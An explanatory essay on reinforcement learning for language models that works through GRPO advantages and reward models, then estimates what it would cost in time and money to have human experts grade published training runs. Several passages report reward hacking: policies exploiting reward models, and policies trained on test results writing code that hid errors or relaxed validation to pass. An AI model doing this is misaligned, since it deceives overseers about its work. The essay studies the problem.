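# Why reinforcement learning at scale cannot be rewarded directly by human experts

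## How a reward trains a language model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system makes attempts at a task, receives a number called a reward for each attempt, and changes so that attempts with high rewards become more likely. Developers of language models apply it late in training, after a model has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The primer *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as a way of shifting probability among outputs, most of which the model could already produce. The algorithm needs only the reward and does not have to differentiate, or even know, the procedure that produced it, so the reward can come from a program, another model, or a person.

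The mathematics therefore allows a human expert to supply the rewards. Only the number and timing of the scores that training requires could rule the expert out.

### One training step

The model being trained is called the policy. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from prompt to final output. Each training step goes as follows.

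1. The training software draws a batch of prompts from a pool of tasks.
2. The policy produces several rollouts for each prompt. It picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the rollouts differ. The rollouts for one prompt form a group.
3. A grader gives every rollout a reward.
4. The software compares each reward with the rest of its group. The result is the rollout's advantage, positive if it did better than the group's average and negative if it did worse.
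5. An update to the policy's weights makes the tokens of above-average rollouts more probable and the tokens of below-average rollouts less so.

The next step starts with the changed policy. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the report on an influential reasoning model, describes steps of 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, or 512 rewards per step. *MiMo-V2.6* (LLM-Core Xiaomi, 2026) describes a more recent system that uses 1,568 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or about 25,000 rewards per step. Training runs commonly last hundreds or thousands of steps. For the larger of Xiaomi's two models, machines produced the rollouts (43.8% of the compute), updated the weights (43.5%), and graded the rollouts (12.7%).

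Rewards have to arrive after the policy has written its rollouts and before its weights change, so experts cannot grade next week's rollouts in advance. A developer could instead grade a fixed stock of outputs once, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek report, contains a test of this approach. It compared training a small model on correct answers sampled from its starting version with training it on correct answers sampled afresh as it improved. On two mathematics benchmarks, the methods performed similarly early on, but fresh sampling was clearly ahead later. Developers can reuse an answer key to grade fresh outputs, whereas an expert would have to read each new one.

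### One group, worked by hand

The comparison within a group comes from an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. The usual method before it, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that model and uses the group's own average. For rollout i with reward r_i,

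A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Take a problem from a 2025 American mathematics competition, the AIME, that Clay and colleagues use in their experiments: find the number of ordered pairs (x, y), both integers between −100 and 100, for which 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The answer is 117. Suppose the policy makes 16 attempts, of which 4 end in 117 and earn a reward of 1, while 12 end in something else and earn 0. The mean is 4/16 = 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. (Some versions divide by n − 1 in the standard deviation, which gives +1.68 and −0.56.)

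Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so training reinforces a pointless detour in a correct attempt along with the rest. Only averaging over many rollouts corrects this. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction in one update, commonly 20%.

The size of the advantages depends on how rare success is.

| Correct out of 16 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
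|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.242 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.242 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

When only one attempt in a group succeeds, that attempt is strongly reinforced, but the group as a whole changes the weights most when half its attempts succeed. Koyluoglu (2026) proves in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* that, for pass-or-fail rewards, the sum of the absolute values of a group's advantages is proportional to the spread of its rewards, which is greatest when passes and failures are equal in number.

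In the top and bottom rows, every reward equals the mean, so the spread is zero. The software then sets every advantage to zero, and the group contributes nothing to the update, whether all sixteen attempts succeeded or all failed. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, all the attempts in a group of size G receive the same reward with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For G = 16, that is about 1% at p = 0.25 and 85% at p = 0.01. Real task pools contain many problems at the extremes. When Koyluoglu gave a small model eight attempts at each of 37,970 mathematics problems, it got either none or all of them right on 51.4% of the problems.

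A common remedy, from the training system *DAPO* (2025), is to discard uniform groups and keep sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. Xiaomi's team does the same. When a program does the grading, this wastes only computing time. But a group has to be graded before anyone can tell that it is uniform, so if an expert marked outputs pass or fail on a pool like Koyluoglu's, about half of the labels would have no effect on the model.

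A finer scale, say 0 to 100, would break most of the ties, but small grading errors could then have large effects. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so a group in which four rollouts score 71 and twelve score 70 gets exactly the advantages worked out above, +1.73 and −0.58. This is useful if the one-point gap reflects a real difference in quality. If it reflects only the grader's mood that day, the update is just as large but its direction is arbitrary. The same arithmetic gives a uniformly strict grader and a uniformly lenient one the same advantages, provided that one grader marks the whole group. If the two split a group, their difference in strictness changes the advantages.

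### Tasks a program can check, and tasks it cannot

The competition problem is a verifiable task. A few lines of code can extract the final answer, compare it with 117 and return 1 or 0, as many times as needed. The reasoning training in *DeepSeek-R1* relied on checks of this kind. The model put its mathematics answers in a box at the end of the response, and its programs were run against test cases. Developers work hard to put tasks into this form. For *DAPO*, a language model rewrote problems whose answers were difficult for code to compare. Where the solution was (a + √b)/c, the new version asked for a + b + c, an integer that code can compare without error. Xiaomi's team did something similar for computer security. Its policy must construct an input that triggers a particular known bug, and a program accepts the input only if the crash matches the recorded type and location.

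Some developers choose to use reinforcement learning only on tasks that a program can check. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes relying entirely on program checks, which was possible because every prompt in the corpus allowed one. This avoided the need for a trained grader, whose noise might overwhelm the reward signal.

An open-ended task has no such check. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) gives the example of reading a proposal for a research project and writing a detailed plan, about 1,000 words long, for the best first experiment. A program can check the plan's length, but not whether the experiment would answer the question or whether a cheaper one would have been enough.

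A lot of professional work falls between these cases. For office workflows, Xiaomi's team breaks the job into small yes-or-no items. Code checks the items with a definite answer, such as a value in a database or the format of a file, and a language model judges the rest. A single task therefore often has both verifiable and open-ended parts, and the open-ended part tends to be what a client would pay an expert for.

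*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, sorts the methods for this stage of training by whether a learned judge or a program supplies the score. An expert who read every rollout would be the most direct source, but would have to read sixteen research plans for every proposal in every step. In practice, developers use a learned grader, meaning any model that scores rollouts in a person's place. It may be a prompted judge, which is a general language model that grades according to written instructions, or a reward model.

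### Reward models

A reward model turns a limited stock of human judgments into a score for any response. People find it hard to say that a response deserves 6.8 out of 10 and much easier to say which of two they prefer, so developers collect choices. They then take a language model, replace the layer that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single number, and fit it so that the numbers predict the choices. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, use the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores rA and rB, the probability that a person prefers A is

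exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB)).

Equal scores mean a probability of one half. With rA = 2 and rB = 1, the formula gives a 73% probability that the person chooses A. If the person chooses B instead, fitting raises rB and lowers rA. The size of the adjustment is one minus the probability the model had given to the person's choice, so it is larger here (0.73) than if the person had chosen A (0.27). After many thousands of choices, the scores order most pairs roughly as the raters would.

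The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both does not change the result. This suits GRPO, which also depends on how the rewards for responses to one prompt compare, not on their absolute level.

Using a reward model saves a lot of human labor. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward model then scored responses to about 31,000 prompts without any human labels.

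Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward to stop the policy from drifting toward odd text that happens to score well. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. It helps keep the language fluent, and according to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), it also keeps outputs close to those the reward model saw in training. *DAPO* omits the penalty on the grounds that a policy learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. The risk is small when a program grades the answers, because 117 is still the right answer even if the reasoning behind it is strange. The training objective in *MiMo-V2.6* also has no KL term, although some of its tasks are not checked by a program.

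In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called reward models "just a vibe check" (quoted in Willison, 2024). They give high scores to the kind of response human raters tend to like, which he considered a stand-in for solving the problem. He added that a policy trained against a reward model soon learns to exploit it, and he asked how anyone would give an objective reward for summarizing an article or telling a joke. The Decoder reports that he drew a comparison with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players by training on wins and losses. If AlphaGo had been trained the way chatbots were, he said, it would have learned from perhaps 100,000 human opinions about which of two board positions looked better.

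Karpathy also held that nobody had yet convincingly shown reinforcement learning at production scale in an open domain, but that claim is now out of date. Xiaomi's 2026 training run includes open-ended design tasks for websites, slides and 3D scenes, which its graders score against written criteria and then by comparing the results within each group. His worry about gaming has held up better. Five months after his post, *DeepSeek-R1* limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second stage of reinforcement learning, because more steps risked this kind of exploitation. A grader with written criteria is still a proxy, though a more explicit one than Karpathy had in mind.

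### Experts, crowd raters and users

To rate outputs for InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and ScaleAI, and screened them for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and for skill at spotting harmful output. These crowd raters followed instructions carefully but had no special knowledge of the subjects they judged. One of OpenAI's sample prompts is a request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach and makes friends with a seal, and any attentive reader can rank four such stories.

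The contractors also had not written the prompts themselves. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that labelers had to guess what the writer wanted from the text of the request alone. A user knows the purpose of the request and often learns whether the answer worked. But someone who asks for a contract clause or about a drug interaction usually asks because they lack the knowledge to catch a mistake in the reply.

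The Bradley–Terry fit works the same way whether humans or models made the choices. For its helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek's team assembled 66,000 pairs of responses in which its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, had picked the better one. A reward model can't contain more knowledge of a field than the judgments it was trained on reflect, unless the model it started from already did.

An expert here is someone whose training lets them tell sound work in a field from work that only looks sound, such as a working researcher for the experiment plan or a lawyer in the relevant area for a legal memo. Ye and Benton consider the case where experts can judge the outputs well, but few people are qualified or each judgment takes very long, and the policy writes far faster than the experts can read. Much research on supervising AI instead assumes that the outputs have become too difficult for any person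 to judge.

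## Published training runs and the rollouts they used

Every rollout in a training run needs a reward. The number of rollouts is the number of prompts per step, multiplied by the number of rollouts per prompt and the number of steps. Few developers publish all three numbers. DeepSeek's figures for a run it described in 2025 give a total of 5.3 million rollouts, and Xiaomi's figures for two runs in 2026 give about 750,000 each.

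### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was the experimental forerunner of DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning straight from a pretrained model, without first showing it worked examples, and programs supplied the rewards. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the run lasted 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts each:

512 × 10,400 = 5,324,800 rollouts.

DeepSeek-AI's supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that the run used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours. DeepSeek puts the cost at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. That works out to a new step every 69 seconds and 7.5 rewards per second for more than eight days. Each rollout cost just under 4 cents, including the computing for the weight updates.

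DeepSeek chose tasks that could be graded automatically. Its pool of reasoning questions for reinforcement learning contained 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to determine.

DeepSeek-R1 was also trained on open-ended tasks such as creative writing, editing and role-play. The supplement lists 66,000 general questions and two reward models for these tasks, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The second stage ran for 1,700 steps at 512 rollouts per step, or about 870,000 rollouts. The 400 steps that used preference-based rewards account for about 205,000 of these, some of which were for reasoning problems with checkable answers.

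### MiMo-V2.6

Xiaomi's two models, Pro and Flash, are agents that work through a task over many turns, running commands and reading the results before they submit a final product. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that each training step used 25,088 rollouts, averaging between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens each. That many tokens of English prose would be roughly the length of a novel, but much of each rollout is code and tool output, and a grader who looked only at the final product could skip most of it.

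TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that the models completed 30 steps in less than six days, using about 750,000 rollouts, at a cost of $2.62 million for Pro and $850,000 for Flash. The report is unclear about whether the 750,000 covers one model or both, but readings from Xiaomi's public training dashboard show that it is the count for each model. On September 17, the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reported in *罗福莉也学雷军玩直播！小米新模型训练首次公开，一小时狂烧20万* (2026) that Pro had used about 301,000 rollouts by step 12 and Flash about 426,000 by step 17. Both figures match 25,088 rollouts per step, or 752,640 over 30 steps, so the two runs together used about 1.5 million.

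Xiaomi used a seventh as many rollouts per model as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but each one cost far more, at about $3.48 for Pro and $1.13 for Flash. Pro's cost per step also rose during training. The first 12 steps cost $806,349, an average of about $67,000 each, and the final total implies an average of about $101,000 for the remaining 18. Longer rollouts probably explain part of the increase, because *MiMo-V2.6* shows that token use grew as the models improved.

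The tasks were 68% coding, 13% aesthetic design, 12% general tool use, 4% computer security and 3% following instructions spread over a long context. If those shares held in every batch, aesthetic design accounted for about 3,300 rollouts per step and 98,000 over the run. Of the published rollouts, these most clearly require taste, and they are a small part of the total.

Xiaomi's reinforcement learning run left out some of the work that people would most want an expert to judge. Its team lists scientific research and long game-development projects among the areas where results are hard to check reliably during training. For open-domain tasks without a dependable reward, the team trained teacher models on synthetic demonstrations. After reinforcement learning ended, the main model learned from those teachers, which scored its output token by token.

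### What Xiaomi's grading money bought

Grading cost about $330,000, which was 12.7% of the Pro budget and 44 cents per rollout used for training. A unit test costs almost nothing by comparison. Most of the tasks were coding tasks that came with tests, but Xiaomi's team wanted its graders to separate good solutions from poor ones that also passed.

It used two methods. Before training, a model studied earlier attempts at some of the tasks that the policy usually solved and wrote criteria specific to each task. During training, a grader scored each rollout for the quality of its solution and for how the policy had worked, and the software multiplied these scores by the test result. A passing solution with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 gets a reward of 0.72, and any failing solution gets 0. The policy can therefore still learn from a group in which all sixteen attempts pass, because their rewards differ.

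For the remaining coding tasks, a grader model compared all the attempts in a group. It could open the code and run further tests, and it ranked the passing solutions. For example, in a group with 4 passes out of 16, each pass starts with an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each failure with −0.25, because Xiaomi's version does not divide by the standard deviation. If the grader gives two of the passes a quality factor of 1 and the other two a factor of 0.5, the software multiplies their advantages by these factors, then scales all four up equally so that they again add up to 3. The better solutions end at +1.00 and the poorer ones at +0.50, while the failures stay at −0.25.

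*MiMo-V2.6* tests the side-by-side comparison on Flash, using only coding tasks. Without the comparison, rollouts quickly grew longer, more of them hit the length limit, and the pass rate became hard to improve. With it, the pass rate kept rising through step 52. Separate audits found that policies trained on test results alone increasingly wrote code that hid errors or relaxed validation to pass. So judgment is needed beyond the 13% of tasks in aesthetic design, because keeping the solutions good required a reader of the code even where a program could check whether the code worked.

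The run also needed the grader to be available at all times. Xiaomi had to restart Pro after step 14 because the grader had become unreachable over the network.

### From totals to rewards per second

*FlashNext-RL* (Yao and He, 2026) used a smaller system, with 32 chips, to train a model on software engineering tasks. The aim was to demonstrate efficient training rather than to produce a finished model. Over steps 5 to 15, an average step took 22.4 minutes and collected 1,393 rollouts, of which 1,026 were used in the update. The median rollout had 29,000 tokens.

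| Run | Rollouts trained on per step | Steps | Total trained on | Time | Cost | Rewards per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 32 × 16 = 512 | 10,400 | 5,324,800 | 198 hours | $202,000 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, second stage | 32 × 16 = 512 | 1,700 | 870,400 | – | – | – |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1,568 × 16 = 25,088 | 30 | 752,640 | under 6 days | $2.62 million | over 1.45 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 1,568 × 16 = 25,088 | 30 | 752,640 | under 6 days | $850,000 | over 1.45 |
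| FlashNext-RL, steps 5–15 | about 1,026 | 11 | about 11,300 | 4.1 hours | – | 1.0 (counting discarded rollouts) |

The totals differ by a factor of nearly 500, but the rates differ by a factor of less than 8. Even the small demonstration needed about one reward per second.

If a judgment takes one minute, a run that needs 7.5 rewards per second needs about 450 graders working at all times. Each of Xiaomi's runs would need at least 87, and the aesthetic design tasks alone would need about 11. The number of graders grows in proportion to the time per judgment, so if each judgment took an hour, the design tasks would need about 680 graders at once. That may be possible, but it would take several shifts of qualified people, and an hour of a specialist's time costs far more than the rollout.

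These figures are averages, and rollouts actually arrive unevenly. *MiMo-V2.6* compares 25 sources of tasks and finds that the average rollout took 66 times as long for the slowest source as for the fastest. A staff of experts would need enough people in each subject to keep up, because an idle lawyer cannot take over a backlog of 3D scenes.

### Why the number is hard to cut

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information, so the 5.3 million rewards in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run carried at most 5.3 million bits. That is about 0.67 megabytes, less than many digital photographs. If the rewards in one of Xiaomi's runs had been purely pass or fail, they would have fitted into 94 kilobytes.

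The limit of one bit applies only when passing and failing are equally likely. If the policy passes with probability p, the average information in a reward is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A pass-or-fail reward carries an average of 0.81 bits when the policy succeeds one time in four, 0.34 bits at one in sixteen, and 0.08 bits at one in a hundred. The average falls because most attempts fail, and an expected failure carries little information.

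Text to imitate carries much more information per token than rewards do. After its first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek assembled about 805,000 examples for R1 to imitate. They averaged 5,355 tokens each, according to the supplement, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. Even if each token carried only a tenth of a bit that the model could not already predict, the examples would hold about 54 megabytes of new information, some 80 times the most that R1-Zero's rewards could hold. The comparison is rough, because a bit about whether a whole solution works can be more useful than a bit about the next word, but it does explain why a single reward changes the policy so little. In Xiaomi's runs, one reward had to cover more than 100,000 tokens.

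An expert could give a score instead of a pass or a fail, and a perfectly reliable score from 0 to 100 would carry up to 6.7 bits. Ranking sixteen rollouts would carry up to 44 bits, since there are 16! possible orders, compared with up to 16 bits for sixteen pass-or-fail verdicts. By this measure, a full ranking cuts the number of rollouts needed by less than a factor of three, and the expert has to do more work for each group. Written comments contain far more information, but the update rule uses only numbers, so a developer needs some other method to use them.

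Smaller groups save less than they seem to, because more of them are uniform and the baseline average is less reliable. With a success rate of 25%, cutting the group from sixteen rollouts to four raises the share of uniform groups from about 1% to 32%.

Even with a sensible group size, many graded rollouts are discarded. Yao and He dropped every group whose rollouts all received the same reward, which removed 26% of the rollouts they had collected. The share rose from 18% at step 5 to 35% at step 15. Xiaomi drops such groups too, so its graders scored at least 752,640 rollouts. If Xiaomi had also dropped 26%, the number would be a little over a million per model.

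Stopping training early gives up some of the improvement. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software projects, Pro's score rose from 58.4 to 72.6 over its 30 steps, and Flash's rose from 48.7 to 65.7. *MiMo-V2.6* shows both scores rising steadily with spending.

### How long a grade stays useful

Training works best on fresh rollouts, so a developer cannot spread the grading of one batch over months or use each grade many times. Training systems allow some delay, though. The supplement describes a companion run on a smaller model in which the policy generated 8,192 outputs at a time. The software split these into 16 batches of 512 and updated the weights after each, so by the last batch the policy had changed 15 times since generating the outputs. At the pace of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 16 steps take about 18 minutes. Xiaomi's system allows a longer delay. It runs rollouts, grading and weight updates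 at the same time, and its settings include a staleness limit of 4, which lets a rollout lag a few versions behind the policy it trains. With steps of up to 4.8 hours, four steps last at most about 19 hours.

To correct for the lag, the software weights each token's update by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability when it was generated. Xiaomi initially excluded tokens with a ratio below 0.2 or above 5 from the update, and adjusted these bounds during training. A token whose probability has risen from 2% to 12% has a ratio of 6, so under the initial bounds the grade no longer affects it.

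An expert's verdict on an old rollout remains true, even though the policy has since become much more or much less likely to produce that rollout. Old verdicts can still help train a reward model, but they cannot directly guide the training of a policy that has changed.

Human graders in a system like Xiaomi's would have a deadline closer to a working day than to a second. This makes the delay less of an obstacle than it first appears, but they would still have to grade 25,000 new rollouts for every step.

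The developer could also pause training to wait for human grades. 爱范儿 put the combined cost of Xiaomi's two runs at about $30,900 an hour. If both had paused for a day after each of their 30 steps while still paying for the chips, the pauses would have cost about $22 million, more than six times as much as the training. Releasing the chips between steps would avoid most of that expense, but training would still take about a month longer. This is technically possible, but a company that expects its competitors to release new models within weeks has little reason to accept the delay.

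### What the published numbers leave out

Developers need rewards for more than the final run. TechNode's *Xiaomi livestreams MiMo-V2.6 reinforcement-learning runs* (2026) quotes the project's head, Luo Fuli, as saying the team had spent nearly six months studying how far reinforcement learning could scale. *MiMo-V2.6* mentions some of the experiments. In one, the team trained Pro with and without a certain component frozen and tracked the difference over 20 steps. If those steps used the full batch size, each version took about 500,000 rollouts. Before training, a coding agent also attempted each coding task four times so that another agent could check whether the tests were fair. With human graders, every such experiment would need its own round of labels.

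The largest American laboratories generally do not publish the batch sizes, step counts and rollout totals of their training runs. Microsoft AI (2026) says it built the reinforcement learning for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 to make steady gains over "many thousands of steps", but the number of rollouts also depends on the batch size. Five thousand steps would take 2.6 million rollouts at DeepSeek's batch size and 125 million at Xiaomi's.

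Neither a budget nor benchmark scores are enough to estimate how many rollouts a training run used. At the prices per rollout of DeepSeek-R1-Zero and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, $100 million would buy between 29 million and 2.6 billion rollouts. Pro and Flash trained on the same number of rollouts, yet Pro gained 14 points on DeepSWE and Flash gained 17. Pro's final score of 71.9 is close to the 74.0 that Xiaomi lists for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but the two companies could have reached those scores with very different amounts of pretraining, imitation and reinforcement learning.

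The most important missing figure for human grading is the share of rollouts that need judgment, though Xiaomi's breakdown by type of task allows a rough estimate for one developer. A laboratory that trained mainly on legal memos and research plans could use fewer rollouts than DeepSeek-R1-Zero and still need far more expert hours.

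## Timed and priced expert grading

The labor cost of grading a training run is the number of rollouts multiplied by the time per grade and the grader's hourly wage. The published runs provide the number of rollouts. Several research teams have timed expert graders, who took from a few minutes to two and a half hours per item.

### Professional work

The most useful measurement comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test that OpenAI built from real work in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, journalists and industrial engineers. The professionals who wrote the tasks had an average of 14 years of experience. OpenAI recruited other experts from the same occupations as graders. Each grader received the original request, any reference files and two or more unlabeled pieces of finished work, then ranked the pieces and wrote a detailed justification.

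Experts took an average of 109 minutes to grade a task for the first time, according to OpenAI's monitoring software. Professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do the task from scratch, by the experts' own estimates. So a first review took about 27% as long as the work.

OpenAI estimated the average cost of a first review at $86 by multiplying the time it took by the median US wage for the occupation, which works out to about $47 an hour. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that the estimate is probably too low, because they deliberately recruited people with more experience than the median worker.

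On the other hand, the 109 minutes may overstate the time needed per output, because they include the time it takes to understand the task. An expert who grades a second output for the same task does not have to start over. This could save a lot of time in reinforcement learning, where a group contains sixteen attempts at one task. The average comparison in the study still took more than an hour, which suggests a modest saving, but its graders may not have seen the same task many times.

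Expert grading on this scale is practical for testing a finished model. OpenAI sampled each model three times on each of 220 tasks and had three experts grade every sample, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. If each comparison had taken as long as a first review, the grading would have cost about $170,000, close to the $202,000 that DeepSeek spent on computing for all of R1-Zero's training. But 1,980 comparisons would be enough for fewer than four of R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps, and for less than a tenth of one training step of MiMo-V2.6.

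### Mathematical proofs

Several teams have paid or organized people to grade mathematical proofs by hand, mostly to test how well models can do it.

For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 model-written solutions to problems from recent olympiads and similar competitions. Annotators, most of them with graduate training in mathematics, marked each of the 1,860 steps as correct or incorrect, and three rounds of human review followed. The work took over 500 hours, or at least two and a half hours per solution. If the initial marking and the three reviews were equally long, each took just under 40 minutes per solution.

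University-level proofs took less time to grade. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 evaluators with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours grading more than 1,300 proofs. That averages about 46 minutes per proof, or perhaps 23 minutes for each evaluator, since two people graded each proof where possible. Each evaluator gave a score on a six-point scale, justified it, and marked where the errors were.

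The fastest grading figure comes from *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Four undergraduates labeled 864 proofs as correct or incorrect in about 90 hours, or just over six minutes per proof. Two people labeled each proof and a third settled disagreements, so a single reading took about three minutes. The set contained 48 proofs for each of 18 competition problems, so an annotator could learn a problem once and then read many attempts at it, much as a grader would in reinforcement learning.

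For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), thirteen judges graded over 5,000 proofs in four weeks. All were former contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists in their countries' selection for it. Even if they all worked full time, they spent an average of no more than about 25 minutes per proof. The project designed its grading process for judges who could not reasonably study each problem for hours.

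Reading speed alone cannot explain differences this large. The slowest project asked for a verdict on every step and checked it three more times, while the fastest asked for a single yes or no from people already familiar with the problem. A developer can choose a cheaper grade, but it gives less information. A grade of "incorrect," for example, does not show where the proof failed.

None of these projects reports a price per proof. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) calls expert evaluation the gold standard for proofs but says its cost and time requirements limit larger studies. The team therefore built an automatic grader, but still relied on human experts for its main results.

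### Pay and workforce

Experts who train AI models often earn more than the median wage in their occupation. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics, and up to $120 for software engineers. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* describes the highest-paid workers.

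Typical rates are lower and vary widely. *The AI Training Rate Card* from AITraining.jobs compiles listings from the platforms that hire for this work. On December 4, 2026, the median rate for mathematics and science roles open to US residents was $90 an hour. In law, medicine and finance, one platform's median was $300 and another's was $24. These are advertised rates, not actual earnings. The $90 median is still nearly twice the $47 implied by OpenAI's estimate.

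Mercor, a San Francisco company whose clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, is one of the largest employers of these experts. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 per person a day, or one and a half hours of work at $90 an hour, so most of them must be working part time. One Mercor listing, *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, is for 10 to 20 hours a week at $50 to $60 an hour.

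Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company's network has more than five million experts. If they had all shared $4 million a day, each would have received about 80 cents, so five million can't be the number working at any one time. The 30,000 figure is a better guide to how much grading Mercor could deliver next month.

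### The cost of grading two published runs

Suppose that experts had graded every rollout of DeepSeek-R1-Zero as carefully as OpenAI's experts graded a task for the first time. The cost would have been

5,324,800 × $86 = $458 million,

and the time

5,324,800 × 109 / 60 = 9.7 million hours.

That is about 4,650 years of full-time work at 2,080 hours a year. The grading would have cost roughly 2,300 times as much as the computing.

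By the same calculation, grading one step of MiMo-V2.6 would have cost 25,088 × $86 = $2.16 million and taken about 45,600 hours. Grading all 30 steps would have cost $65 million, compared with Xiaomi's computing bill of $2.62 million for all 30 steps of the Pro model.

Neither company had to pay this amount, because programs could check most of the work. The calculation shows what the same amount of training would cost if only a professional could judge the work.

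If each grade instead took one minute and the grader earned $20 an hour, R1-Zero's grades would cost $1.8 million, and one MiMo-V2.6 step would take 418 hours of grading and cost $8,400. A minute might be enough for a crowd rater to choose between two short stories. The table repeats the calculation for some of the proof-grading times, using $90 an hour for trained mathematicians and $20 for undergraduates.

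| Kind of judgment | Minutes per item | Hourly wage | Cost per item | All of R1-Zero | One MiMo-V2.6 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad solution, every step marked and reviewed three times | 150 | $90 | $225 | $1.2 billion; 13.3 million hours | $5.6 million; 62,700 hours |
| Professional work, first review | 109 | $47 | $86 | $458 million; 9.7 million hours | $2.16 million; 45,600 hours |
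| University-level proof, usually two graders | 46 | $90 | $69 | $367 million; 4.1 million hours | $1.7 million; 19,200 hours |
| Competition proof, yes or no, at least two undergraduates | 6.25 | $20 | $2.08 | $11 million; 555,000 hours | $52,000; 2,600 hours |
| One-minute judgment | 1 | $20 | $0.33 | $1.8 million; 89,000 hours | $8,400; 418 hours |

The main barrier is the time an expert has to spend on each output. The professional review costs 258 times as much as the one-minute judgment because it takes 109 times as long and the wage is 2.4 times as high. If each grade took a minute, even lawyers at $400 an hour would cost only $167,000 per MiMo-V2.6 step, less than a tenth of the price of full reviews at the median wage. The $20 assumption is low for Mercor, whose generalists earn two to three times as much, but correcting it raises the cost of grading R1-Zero only to about $5 million.

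A minute of human grading can cost less than automatic grading. Xiaomi's automatic grading cost 44 cents per rollout for Pro, while a minute of human time at $20 an hour costs 33 cents. Labor cost is therefore not the obstacle to having humans grade quick judgments of taste.

The grading time a developer can afford also depends on the cost of producing each rollout. Each Pro rollout cost $3.48, including automatic grading. At $47 an hour, an expert could spend about four and a half minutes on each one before human grading doubled the total bill. An R1-Zero rollout cost just under 4 cents, which buys about seven seconds of a rater's time at $20 an hour. As agents take on longer tasks and rollouts become more expensive, human grading becomes cheaper by comparison, but only if reading time does not grow as well, which it probably does on long professional tasks.

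Having one expert grade each whole group would reduce these totals. If the first rollout took 109 minutes and each of the other fifteen took only ten, because the task was familiar by then, the group would take 259 minutes instead of 1,744. The grading cost would fall from $458 million to about $68 million for R1-Zero, and from $2.16 million to $320,000 for a MiMo-V2.6 step. Ten minutes is an optimistic guess for a legal memo or a financial model, but the undergraduates' three minutes per reading show that repeated grading of short work can be fast. Even with this saving, grading all 30 steps would cost nearly $10 million, almost four times Pro's whole computing bill.

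### Grading in parallel

In principle, 30,000 experts could share R1-Zero's 9.7 million hours of grading, which equal 4,650 working years. Each expert would work 322 hours, or eight weeks full-time.

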